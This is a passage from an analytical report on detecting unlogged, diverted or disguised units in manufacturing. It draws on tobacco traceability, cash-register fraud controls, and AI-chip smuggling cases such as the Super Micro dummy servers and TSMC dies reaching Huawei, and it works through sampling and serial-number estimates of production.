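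The device records code checks, so its log has the same limit as an HSM's. It makes no entry for a pack that leaves the line before the coding step or is made on a machine in another building. A video might show packs without codes, but an official would have to request it within nine months and watch the right part. A factory could also print the same valid code on two packs, and the authorities would have to come across both to detect the duplicate.

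Independence is also hard to ensure, because a supplier of these devices can be formally independent of the tobacco industry and still have the factory as its customer. Suppliers declare on a Cyprus Ministry of Finance form that they are independent of the industry in legal form, organisation and decision-making, but the same form has a space for the name of the manufacturer that receives the service.

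### Whether the tobacco system works

Ward, in *ITSA Calls for Reform as EU Reviews Tobacco Traceability System*, reports that the Commission credits the traceability codes with helping to maintain a long decline in illicit trade. But the consultancy KPMG considers the illicit market to be growing. It estimates that illicit cigarettes reached 41.8 billion in 2025, or 10.3% of EU consumption, with €16.7 billion in lost tax (EU Reporter, 2026).

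Everyone involved has an interest in the answer. KPMG did its study for Philip Morris, the Commission was judging its own law, and Ward's article appeared on the website of a trade body for tax stamps. BAT's *EU tobacco law evaluation jeopardises 2040 smoke-free goal by sidelining crucial evidence* points out that the Commission's own scrutiny board gave the evaluation a negative opinion, but BAT is a cigarette company that opposes further regulation.

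The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) concludes that neither the Commission nor the member states have a reliable estimate of the illicit market. Only four of the states that answered the auditors' survey had official data for estimating the market's size, while others relied on industry-funded studies. The report also advises caution with KPMG's figures.

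Seizure figures are a poor substitute for production counts, because a rise could mean more illegal cigarettes or more successful raids. The EU's anti-fraud office reported that its work led to the seizure of about 427 million cigarettes worldwide, around 1% of KPMG's estimate of illegal cigarettes in the EU.

The auditors identify illegal factories as a source of the cigarettes, and 21 of the 27 EU member states reported dismantling such sites in 2023 and 2024. One factory that Belgium closed in 2025 had four industrial production lines running day and night in premises made to look like a legal business. Such factories typically operate for two to four months and recover their set-up costs within weeks. They never apply for codes and have no anti-tampering device, so even flawless records from every legal factory would contain no information about them.

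The auditors found that genuine products make up a shrinking share of seizures compared with counterfeits. This could happen because tracing made it harder for legal manufacturers to supply smugglers, or because illegal factories made more, and the auditors report that illegal production has grown. They do not attribute the change to the codes.

One way to find an unregistered factory is to track what it buys. The EU's traceability rules do not cover raw tobacco or cigarette machines, and customs officers in all four countries the auditors visited complained about the lack of common rules. In July 2025 the Commission proposed closer monitoring of raw tobacco, but not of machines, paper or filters. The proposal had not become law by May 2026.

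The industry's influence is also disputed. About half of the member states have voluntary agreements with tobacco companies, most of them secret. In the four countries that the auditors visited, even the customs authorities did not know what their governments had signed. Officials there valued some of the companies' help, because manufacturers know the machinery and can tell genuine cigarettes from fakes. The auditors worry that the companies may steer enforcement towards their own priorities, for example by focusing it on counterfeits rather than on genuine products that have leaked from their own supply chains. Health Policy Watch's *EU is Failing to Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade and Rising Health Risks* reports that the auditors also warned that the agreements could compromise the independence of national tracking systems.

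### Brazil's counters on the line

In the late 2000s, Brazil's tax authority required counters on cigarette production lines, under a system called Scorpios, and on beer and soft drink lines, under one called Sicobe. The national mint ran both with equipment from SICPA, a Swiss maker of security inks. On the drinks lines, sensors and cameras counted the containers, identified the product and brand, and sent the data to the tax authority. Each container also carried a printed code.

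A counter of this kind detects omissions better than the EU's device because it can register a bottle whether or not the bottle has a code. To hide production, the factory has to stop the counter, bypass it or use another line. The counter can't count cigarettes from abroad, and much of Brazil's illegal supply comes from Paraguay.

Brazil's drinks system, Sicobe, cost the government more than a billion reais a year, because manufacturers could deduct the fee of three centavos per container from other taxes. The tax authority switched it off at the end of 2016, arguing that it cost too much and that other controls could replace it. The federal audit court later ordered its return, but a Supreme Court justice suspended that order in 2025. The cigarette counters stayed in use.

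In 2023 Swiss prosecutors also ordered SICPA to pay 81 million francs for failing to prevent bribery connected with its business in Brazil, Colombia and Venezuela. European critics mostly fear that manufacturers will influence the supplier of the counter, but in Brazil the problem was the supplier's relationship with the officials who were buying it. This does not show that the counts were wrong, but counts are harder to trust when the supplier won its contract through bribery.

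### The sale that nobody rings up

The closest parallel to an unlogged unit is a sale missing from a cash register's records. A restaurant owner can evade tax by deleting sales at the end of the day, often with software known as a zapper, or by taking the cash and never entering the sale.

Since 2017, cash registers in Austria have had to sign each receipt, link it to the previous one and include an encrypted running total of sales. This exposes a deleted receipt. But if a waiter pockets the cash without entering the sale, the log shows no gap, because the next customer's receipt takes the next number.

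Germany introduced security modules for electronic cash registers in 2020. The module assigns a number when the register begins to record an order, before the customer pays. A waiter who enters an order so that the kitchen will cook it, then cancels it after taking the cash, therefore leaves a record. A factory could similarly open a unit's record when the bare board enters the line, rather than when the finished product passes its test. However, when the German rules took effect, they applied only to businesses that used an electronic register, so a shop could avoid them by using a plain cash drawer.

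Tax authorities have reported sizeable gains from such systems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in *Technology Tools to Tackle Tax Evasion and Tax Fraud* (2017) that VAT revenue in the affected sectors in Hungary rose by 15% in the first year after shops had to connect their registers to the tax office. This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the rise may have had other causes. It also doesn't show how much of the rise came from sales that shops would previously have deleted and how much from sales they would never have entered.

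Customers can help detect sales that were never entered, because a receipt is a copy of the record that the seller does not control. Austria requires customers to take the receipt out of the shop, where an inspector may ask to see it. Quebec, which introduced recording devices in restaurants in 2011, also made restaurants give every customer a printed bill. An inspector can eat a meal, pay in cash and later check whether the sale is in the record. The restaurant doesn't know which customer is the inspector, so it risks being caught each time it leaves out a sale.

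The Brazilian state of São Paulo paid customers to help check that shops reported their sales. Shoppers who gave their tax number at the till received a small tax rebate and lottery tickets. They could check online whether the shop had reported the purchase, and complain if it had not. In *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019), the economist Joana Naritomi found that the scheme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21% over four years. Tax revenue rose by 9.3% after deducting the rewards.

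A manufacturer could copy this by letting buyers look up a product's chip ID in the production log, perhaps with a longer warranty as a reward. Honest buyers who unknowingly received an unlogged unit would then report it. But a buyer who knowingly pays less for a grey-market unit has no reason to look up its ID, just as some diners don't complain about a missing bill because they accepted a discount for paying in cash without one.

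## Documented cases of extra, diverted and disguised units

One well-known case of suspected overproduction involves memory cards that cost about $5 each. The recent cases involving AI chips, which cost thousands of times more, are mostly about diversion. The evidence varies in strength. An indictment contains only allegations, a guilty plea is an admission by the person who enters it, and the appearance of a serial number in a document is a fact that may have several explanations.

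### The Kingston memory cards

In December 2009 the engineer Andrew Huang was overseeing production of the chumby One, a small internet-connected device, at a factory in China when the share of boards that worked after soldering suddenly fell. He recounts in *On MicroSD Problems*, on the blog bunniestudios, that all the failing boards had Kingston microSD cards from a single lot of about a thousand. The cards had come from an authorised Kingston distributor.

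Each card stores identification data that a computer can read. Andrew Huang compared an irregular card with a normal one from the same distributor:

| | Irregular card | Normal card |
|---|---|---|
| Lot code | Identical across the whole batch, printed with the logo | Laser-marked, different for every tray of 96 |
| Serial number | 2,400 | 2,623,720,166 |
| Manufacturer code | One he did not recognise | Toshiba's |

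Nobody had set the irregular card's date, so it read as 2000, before 2-gigabyte microSD cards existed. Other cards in the batch also had serial numbers in the hundreds or thousands.

Andrew Huang considered such low numbers typical of a "ghost shift", in which a rogue worker enters the factory late at night and runs the machines off the books. A ghost shift is much like NCC Group's "Sunday run", except that the worker often uses material that the factory had meant to destroy. The Los Angeles Times' *Bad memory card?* (2010) adds that the worker may buy second-grade parts from legitimate manufacturers.

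Kingston at first refused to exchange the cards. Its representatives later exchanged the whole lot and insisted that the cards were authentic, but did not explain the numbers.

Andrew Huang then bought about ten more cards, mostly from small traders in Shenzhen, and dissolved the packaging of several samples in acid. The irregular card had the same controller chip as an obvious fake from a stall where a family was putting unbranded cards into Kingston packets. But its memory chip came from the factories that Toshiba and SanDisk share, as did the memory in every other Kingston card he opened. He hesitated to call the irregular card a fake and instead questioned how Kingston chose its manufacturers.

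This is good evidence of careless production but weaker evidence of unauthorised production. An authorised supplier that had just started a new line could also have low serial numbers and a blank date field. The card's construction also counts against a night shift on Toshiba's own line, because its chips sat side by side, while those in the other cards were stacked. If there was a ghost shift, it was probably at another of Kingston's suppliers.

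A production log could have helped decide between these explanations. If Kingston had required its suppliers to log every card, someone could have looked up number 2,400 under that manufacturer code. An entry would have suggested a sloppy but authorised supplier, and a missing entry would have suggested an extra unit. The log's checks would have passed in both cases, since an omitted card leaves no gap in the log.

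The lookup would have worked only because whoever made the cards was careless. A more careful ghost shift could have copied the ID data from legitimate cards. Printed proof of authenticity was even easier to get. Andrew Huang watched traders in Shenzhen put loose cards into Kingston packets, then add a certificate with a hologram, a serial number and a Kingston web address for checking it.

### The dies that reached Huawei

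In the Huawei case, the factory may well have counted its units correctly but recorded the wrong customer. US export controls restrict what Huawei can buy, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei directly since September 2020. In 2024, the Canadian chip analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC.

According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese authorities and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order reportedly matched the die. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* notes that Sophgo was not on the US restricted list, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm* reports that the company denied any links to Huawei.

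Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Tom's Hardware quotes the think tank's report in *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, industry analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that there were more than 2.9 million. Both estimates are minimums, so they are compatible, but they differ by almost a million dies.

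According to an article reposted on SemiWiki, Patel also estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo, or roughly $170 per die. The dies were very important to Huawei because its Chinese foundry was struggling to make enough. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, and that both figures would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

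The teardown and TSMC's response are strong evidence that TSMC made the dies. Sophgo's role is less certain because the evidence for it is a reported match that Sophgo disputes.

None of these accounts includes a claim that TSMC hid dies from the company that ordered them. A signed log kept by TSMC would probably have recorded the right number of dies, all for Sophgo, and passed every check. Letting the design owner audit the log would not have helped, because a customer secretly buying for Huawei would want an accurate count of the dies it was paying for and would want to keep that count from everyone else.

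TSMC did have one useful piece of evidence, the layout of the chip that Sophgo ordered. It reportedly looked very similar to the Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei before the restrictions. Comparing hashes of the two layouts would not have revealed the similarity, because moving a single wire changes the hash. Somebody would have had to compare the designs themselves and ask why an unrelated company wanted a near copy of Huawei's processor.

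A log could still have helped after the discovery. If each die had carried a chip ID, TechInsights could have read it from the dismantled processor and asked TSMC which order it belonged to. The log would also have given investigators the exact number of dies in that order, which outsiders are still estimating.

Patel and colleagues allege that two companies disguised high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need, by shipping it to China attached to non-functional chips. They write that Chinese buyers could not have imported this memory openly. Patel and colleagues believe the shipments stopped after they exposed them. A production log could have counted every one of those chips correctly without showing that the buyers wanted only the memory.

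### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* lists Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the servers' manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The announcement does not name the manufacturer, but press reports identify it as Super Micro.

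Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

The Southeast Asian company's purchases in 2024 and 2025 totaled $2.5 billion, a figure that news reports often give as the value of the diverted servers alone. The Justice Department quantifies the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, saying that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in that period. It alleges that the scheme as a whole sent "massive quantities" there.

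The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to hide the missing servers. The manufacturer's own compliance staff audited one warehouse in August 2025. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates a US Commerce Department check to December. Before that check, Sun and another broker allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attached them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing it.

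Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November 2026, while Chang was still a fugitive. Sun's plea does not establish Liaw's guilt. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says it has cooperated with them.

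If the allegations are true, a production log would not have caught the scheme, because the manufacturer knew how many servers it had made and sold. Inspectors could have used the log to list the serial numbers they should find in the warehouse, but anyone with the right stickers could have put those numbers on other machines.

A signed chip identity would have been much harder to fake. Suppose each processor holds a private key and the production log contains the matching public key. The inspector picks a server, has it switched on and sends it a new random number. The processor signs the number, and the inspector checks the signature against the log. A dummy has no working processor, so it cannot produce a signature. The inspector could test only a random sample of the servers. If half of the servers in a warehouse were dummies, a sample of ten would include at least one dummy 99.9% of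 the time.

A better dummy could contain a cheap networked computer that forwards the random number to the real server in China and returns the signed answer. The inspector would therefore have to cut off outside connections during the test or take the chosen servers somewhere else. Either would be more work than reading stickers, but the extra work would be small given that the hardware is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

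### Real chips with false labels

In Operation Gatekeeper, another American investigation, smugglers in New Jersey allegedly changed labels to make real Nvidia processors look like another company's product, whereas those in the Super Micro case allegedly did so to make fake servers look real.

EIN Presswire's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, which reproduces a statement by federal prosecutors in Texas, describes the charges against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. Gong's alleged partners obtained Nvidia processors through buyers who claimed the processors were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers then replaced the Nvidia labels with labels bearing the name of an invented company, "SANDKYAN".

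An undercover agent watched the relabelling on 12 May 2025, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. The next day agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment. The charges against Gong are allegations, but the same operation also led to guilty pleas from Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company for smuggling, in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors using false shipping papers. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China.

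Removing a chip's label does not change the ID inside it. If customs officers had switched on a "SANDKYAN" processor and read its signed identity, they would have found an Nvidia product. But they would first have needed a reason to open the box, and a good false label is meant to avoid giving them one.

### A serial number in a loan filing

A serial number can be useful evidence when it appears where the smuggler did not expect anyone to look. In November 2026 a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, used an AI server rack as security for a 96 million yuan loan. The lender's filing with Chinese regulators included the rack's serial number.

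Bloomberg's reporters typed the number into a public warranty database, which listed the product as a GB300 NVL72 made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, according to their article in The Straits Times, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. This rack contains 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra processors, which require a US licence to ship to China. It can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle.

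Gigabyte at first refused to say who had bought the rack. A few days later it said it had matched the serial number to a server it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). It did not name the customer and said it did not know how the hardware had reached China. Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers.

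The filing is better evidence than a label in a warehouse because the borrower had a reason to give the right number. The lender would need it to identify the collateral if the borrower failed to pay. The filing does not quite prove that the rack was in Shanghai, because a dishonest borrower could pledge a rack it did not have and copy the number from elsewhere. A visitor to the site could settle this by querying the processors for their identifiers.

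Gigabyte's sales records linked a unit found in the wrong place to a particular sale, much as a production log would, and gave investigators a company to question. The trail stopped in Malaysia because nobody had published a record of the next sale. A log could require every later owner to sign for the rack, but someone planning to send it to China would probably not sign a truthful entry. Investigators could still start from the last truthful entry.

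Other hardware at the same site was harder to trace. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with H200 processors but gave no serial numbers. Customs records show that it received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025, described as "storage chassis" costing about $264,000 each. At that price, the shipment contained about 42 units. Bloomberg notes that the price is far too high for a storage chassis but plausible for an AI server. This is suspicious, but the price alone cannot identify the machines as serial numbers could.

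### Checking the chips at Megaspeed

The Shanghai site also has ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company founded in 2023 that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and that their relationship is ordinary business. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the hardware to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

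In November 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that senators challenged him about this claim on 3 December 2026. He replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

Huang did accept that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, through what he called "our customers' customers' customer". According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he testified that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. He also said that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia could not inspect some shipments. Nvidia put Megaspeed on the list in June 2025, five months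 before the "no diversion" remark.

An inspector would need to know how many processors should be in Megaspeed's data centres to interpret even a perfect count. Nvidia often sells processors to server makers, which sell the finished machines to someone else, so its sales records may show which server maker bought a processor but not which data centre received it. A count also covers only one day, and processors could leave or arrive the next week.

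Stanciuc (2026) reports that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off in 2025. Shipping records cited by TechSpot show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, and that its suppliers included a unit of Gigabyte. Importing chips into Southeast Asia is not the same as smuggling them into China, but a count based on Nvidia's direct sales would have missed some of what Megaspeed bought.

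The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Justice Department is still investigating. Nvidia has begun to require some foreign cloud companies to verify where their chips are.

Location checks can also miss who is using the chips. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers use the internet to access American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In such cases, every chip could be genuine, correctly counted and in the right building.

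### Labels, chip identities and counts

The table compares what a signed production log could have done in each case with what a signed chip identity could have added.

| Case | State of the evidence | Production log | Signed chip identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingston cards | One engineer's inference, which Kingston disputes | Could have exposed an extra card if someone looked up its ID | Would have stopped a ghost shift from copying ID numbers |
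| TSMC dies | Teardown confirms the maker; Sophgo denies any link to Huawei | Would have shown a correct count for the named customer | Could have traced a die to its order |
| Super Micro servers | Indictment, one guilty plea and one not-guilty plea | Would have shown a correct count | Could have exposed the dummies |
| "SANDKYAN" processors | Criminal complaint and an undercover agent's observation | Would have shown a correct count | Could have exposed the false labels |
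| Shanghai rack | Serial number that Gigabyte matched to a sale | Could have traced the rack to its first buyer | Could have confirmed that the rack was there |

Printed labels were least reliable where someone had prepared for an inspection. The serial number in Shanghai was useful because the borrower wanted to satisfy a bank and probably was not thinking about American export controls. Labels are cheap and worth recording, but an inspector who announces a visit should assume that they will match.

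Signed identities let an inspector tell real units from fake ones, provided that someone switches the units on. TSMC could not have used them to find out who was behind an order. The inspector also needs the production log's list of genuine identities to know which signatures to accept. For diverted AI chips, the list of individual units may therefore be more useful than the total.

### Why known cases are a biased sample

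These cases don't show that diversion is common and overproduction rare, because far more effort went into finding diversion. American agents are looking for AI chips on their way to China, and they have undercover officers and the power to seize goods. Andrew Huang was one engineer trying to exchange a few thousand dollars' worth of memory cards.

Extra units are also harder to recognise than diverted ones. A restricted processor in Shanghai is suspicious because of where it is, but an extra processor in Texas, made from the same masks as the legitimate ones, looks like any other until someone checks its ID against a complete list. Companies that find extra units may prefer to settle privately, because a public dispute could damage both the brand and the supplier.

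Known offenders are probably also more careless than undetected ones. Whoever made the Kingston cards left the date blank, Sun allegedly changed the labels in front of a camera, and Shanghai Shuoyao let a serial number appear in a regulatory filing. A defence that would have caught all of them might do much worse against offenders who avoid such mistakes.

Despite the carelessness behind the Kingston cards, Andrew Huang read their serial numbers only because the boards had failed. If the cards had worked, the factory would have gone on soldering them into products.

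## Checking a log against materials, inspections and units on the market

A design owner can look for extra units before a product fails. It can estimate the factory's output from evidence the factory does not control, such as the materials the factory bought, the goods that left through its gates or the units on sale, and compare the estimate with the log.

### Balancing inputs against outputs

Suppose a foundry processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each, or 600,000 dies. If 75% of them work, it has 450,000 good dies. If it reports a yield of 73%, it accounts for only 438,000 and can keep the other 12,000. Packaged with memory, those dies could become processors worth $360 million, at $30,000 each.

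On paper, the foundry's account balances:

600,000 dies = 438,000 good + 162,000 rejected

The scrap does not match the log, because only 150,000 dies really failed. If the owner asks for all the rejects, the foundry will be 12,000 short. It could make up the difference by handing over the good dies it hid, which would defeat the purpose of hiding them, or by adding failed dies from wafers it never logged.

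An owner who can't collect every reject can estimate the yield by testing a random sample of wafers. Testing 100 wafers (6,000 dies) gives a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, or about 6,600 dies across the whole order. Cutting the margin to 0.5 points, or 3,000 dies, takes about 480 wafers. The real margins are wider, because dies on the same wafer tend to fail together. The owner also has to choose the wafers, since a foundry that wants to understate its yield would offer its worst ones.

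The other parts of the processor provide a second check. Each processor needs several stacks of memory and a package substrate, the small board that connects the chip to the rest of the server. The table shows what the suppliers might report for this order.

| Input | Supplied | Needed per processor | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies, good and bad | 600,000 | 1 | 600,000 |
| Memory stacks | 2,640,000 | 6 | 440,000 |
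| Package substrates | 460,000 | 1 | 460,000 |

The scarcest input limits how many processors the factory can make. If its supplies of that input are enough for 440,000 processors and it reports 438,000, it can have made at most 2,000 more from those supplies, even if the foundry has hidden 12,000 good dies.

This check works only if the factory cannot get more of the scarcest input elsewhere. Blank wafers are probably the easiest to obtain without a record, because a foundry buys them in bulk for all its customers, and an extra run producing 12,000 good dies would need only 267 wafers. A substrate designed for one processor is a better check, although a packaging plant can order spares without attracting much attention. Memory stacks are probably the hardest to obtain, because Nvidia buys them from three companies and 12,000 extra processors would need 72,000 stacks. If the owner buys the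 memory and sends it to the packaging plant, the owner knows exactly how much the plant received.

The plant can still exaggerate its losses. If it claims that 1% of the memory stacks broke and gets replacements, it has 26,400 spare stacks, enough for 4,400 processors.

Machine time is a weaker check. NCC Group gives ten devices every five minutes as a typical rate for a test station. At that rate, one station could test 12,000 extra units in just over four days. NCC Group suggests investigating stations that exceed their normal volume by 50% or 100%, but a manufacturer could stay below those thresholds by spreading the extra units over a few months and several stations. NCC Group also recommends looking at activity during nights, holidays and shift changes, which seems more likely to expose a secret run.

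### Watching the scrap

A factory can defeat most of these balances by falsely reporting scrap, so someone outside the factory has to inspect the scrap and watch it being destroyed. The factory's own signed certificate that it shredded 162,000 dies is not independent evidence.

NCC Group advises owners to track every scrapped unit by serial number, not by weight, and to hire a company to shred the scrap on site. A factory that accounts for scrap by weight could keep the valuable boards and shred something else. In *Part III* of a series on built-in controls for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

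An observer may be unable to read a dead die's ID, but bad dies usually stay behind on the adhesive tape that holds a wafer together during cutting, so the observer can count them there. At a true yield of 75%, each wafer leaves 15 bad dies on average. If the foundry claims a yield of 73%, the average should be 16.2. The difference is too small to notice on one wafer but adds up to 12,000 bad dies over the whole order.

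Destroying rejected dies matters even when they really failed the owner's test. Some still work at a lower speed or with part of their circuitry switched off, and a buyer who cannot get the real product may accept one.

NCC Group also proposes giving the factory a financial reason to account for every unit. The owner charges the factory for each identifier or certificate when the factory uses it, then refunds the charge when the finished unit ships. An honest factory pays only for units it scraps, which the contract has to allow for. NCC Group suggests a charge of perhaps $10, but at that rate a factory that diverted 12,000 AI processors worth $360 million would lose only $120,000 in refunds. To deter this, the charge would have to be close to the value of the product, with a refund for every reject that an observer sees destroyed.

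### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors rarely have time to check every unit. If they choose a share p of the units at random, each bad unit has a chance of 1 − p of escaping. All n bad units escape with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A bad unit could be one missing from the log or one the log lists as scrap. If 300 units are bad and inspectors check 1% of all units, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad unit.

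| Share inspected | Bad units needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 29 |

Aarne and Petrie propose examining about one in every 1,000 finished devices in great detail, to look for secretly altered chips. They calculate that a batch of 1,000 altered devices would give inspectors a 63% chance. (Their footnote mislabels this as the chance of sampling none.)

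The formula holds only if inspectors recognise every bad unit they pick up and the factory can't predict which units they will choose. If inspectors recognise only half of the bad units, the effective share falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to 78%.

More importantly, the formula covers only units that pass through the inspected stream. If the factory sends its 12,000 extra units out through another door, p is zero for all of them, and inspectors will catch none even if they check every unit at the main door. A factory that knows where inspections take place will mix extra units into the official shipments only if it can't ship them another way.

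### Buying units and looking them up

To look for units that avoided inspection, the owner can buy units on the open market and check their IDs against the log. In the example, 12,000 of the 450,000 processors in circulation, or about 2.7%, are missing from the log. A random purchase of 111 processors would have a 95% chance of including at least one unlogged processor. At $30,000 each, the 111 processors would cost about $3.3 million. The owner could instead pay data centres to let it read the signed identities of processors they already have.

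If 300 units bought at random are all in the log, the owner can be 95% confident that unlogged units make up less than about 1% of that market, which could still be about 4,500 units. A random sample is also hard to get, because a factory selling extra units will avoid the dealers its customer uses. Buying from sellers with suspiciously low prices is more likely to turn up an extra unit, but the owner can't infer much about the total from the result.

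Copied IDs make extra processors much harder to find. Suppose each of the 12,000 extra processors carries the ID of a different legitimate one. Every ID is in the log, so the owner can detect a copy only by finding both processors with the same ID. To have a 95% chance of finding one such pair, the owner would have to check about 7,100 processors instead of 111.

Units on the market are easier to check if they connect to the owner's systems, because the owner can then check all of them. NCC Group recommends looking for a device that is active in two places at once, as credit card companies do with cards. It also recommends checking every unit that comes in for repair against the manufacturing records. If 2% of 12,000 extra units came back for repair, the owner would see 240 of them without buying any. But a buyer who knows that a processor is one of the extra units probably won't send it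 in for repair, and may keep it in a data centre with no outside connection.

### Estimating the total from serial numbers

If a manufacturer numbers its units from 1, a few serial numbers are enough to estimate how many it has made. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the usual formula. If the highest of k randomly found numbers is m, the estimated total is:

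m(1 + 1/k) − 1

The formula is derived from the probability that m is the highest number in the sample. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k units from N. The highest number is m in C(m − 1, k − 1) of them, because the other k − 1 numbers must all come from the m − 1 numbers below it. The probability that m is the highest is therefore C(m − 1, k − 1)/C(N, k), and averaging over every possible m gives an expected highest number of k(N + 1)/(k + 1). Setting this equal to the observed m and solving for N gives the formula.

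For example, a factory reports making 10,000 units, and an inspector finds five on the market, the highest numbered 9,200. Five numbers spread over that range are 1,840 apart on average, so the true maximum is probably about one gap higher. The formula gives 11,039. With only five units, the typical error is about 1,900, so the factory's figure is still plausible. A sample of 100 would reduce the typical error to about 1%. A single unit numbered 10,400 would be stronger evidence of underreporting than the estimate, because a factory that made 10,000 units and numbered them in order would not have reached that number.

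Clark and colleagues also derive a formula for when the first serial number is unknown. It estimates the total as s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1, where s is the difference between the highest and lowest numbers found. This would suit an order whose numbers start partway through a factory's range.

### What happened when the Allies tried it

In early 1943, a unit at the American embassy in London began using the markings on captured German equipment to estimate production. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) compares the unit's estimates of monthly tank production with German records that became available after the war.

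| Month | Tanks actually made | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from other Allied intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The method also worked well for tyres. For early 1943, the analysts estimated production of 175,500 tyres a month, 6% below the official average for that year. Other intelligence estimates ranged from 900,000 to 1.2 million. The analysts' first tyre study used a sample of about 0.3% of production.

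The method's results are impressive, though partly because the other estimates were so bad. An error of 6% would still be too large to reveal the 12,000 hidden dies, which are 2.7% of the good ones.

The work was also messier than the formula suggests because the numbers on tank chassis came in blocks that distinguished one model from another, with gaps between them, according to *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023). Ruggles and Brodie explain that the analysts estimated the size of the gaps from the last two digits of the numbers in the sample, which would have been spread evenly from 00 to 99 if the Germans had used every number. For the Mark II tank, 42% of the numbers were in the lowest quarter of a block and only 10% in the highest, so the makers had often stopped before a block was full. Gearbox numbers had no such gaps, which made them much more useful. The simple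 formula became public later, and *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) credits a 1952 paper by Goodman for this.

Just before the Normandy landings, the analysts estimated production of the new Panther tank from only two captured examples. Each tank had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of its mould. The newer tank had about 20 tyres from one company, with mould numbers as high as 77, so the formula gives 80 moulds for that company. British manufacturers told the analysts how many tyres a mould could produce, and the analysts subtracted replacement tyres. They estimated that 270 tanks were made in February 1944, and the true figure was 276.

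This method counts tools instead of products. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests something similar for chip factories, where inspectors could use the floor area or the number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips a plant could make. But a plant can make fewer units than its capacity allows. The Panther estimate was accurate because the tyre makers were using their moulds at close to full capacity.

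A balance of materials sets only an upper limit on production, because some of the materials may still be in a warehouse. For example, analysts counted parts for the V-1 flying bomb and concluded that Germany had built 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The true number was probably no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal had held up final assembly while the parts makers carried on. An inspector who treated parts as finished products would have accused an honest factory of hiding 12,000 bombs.

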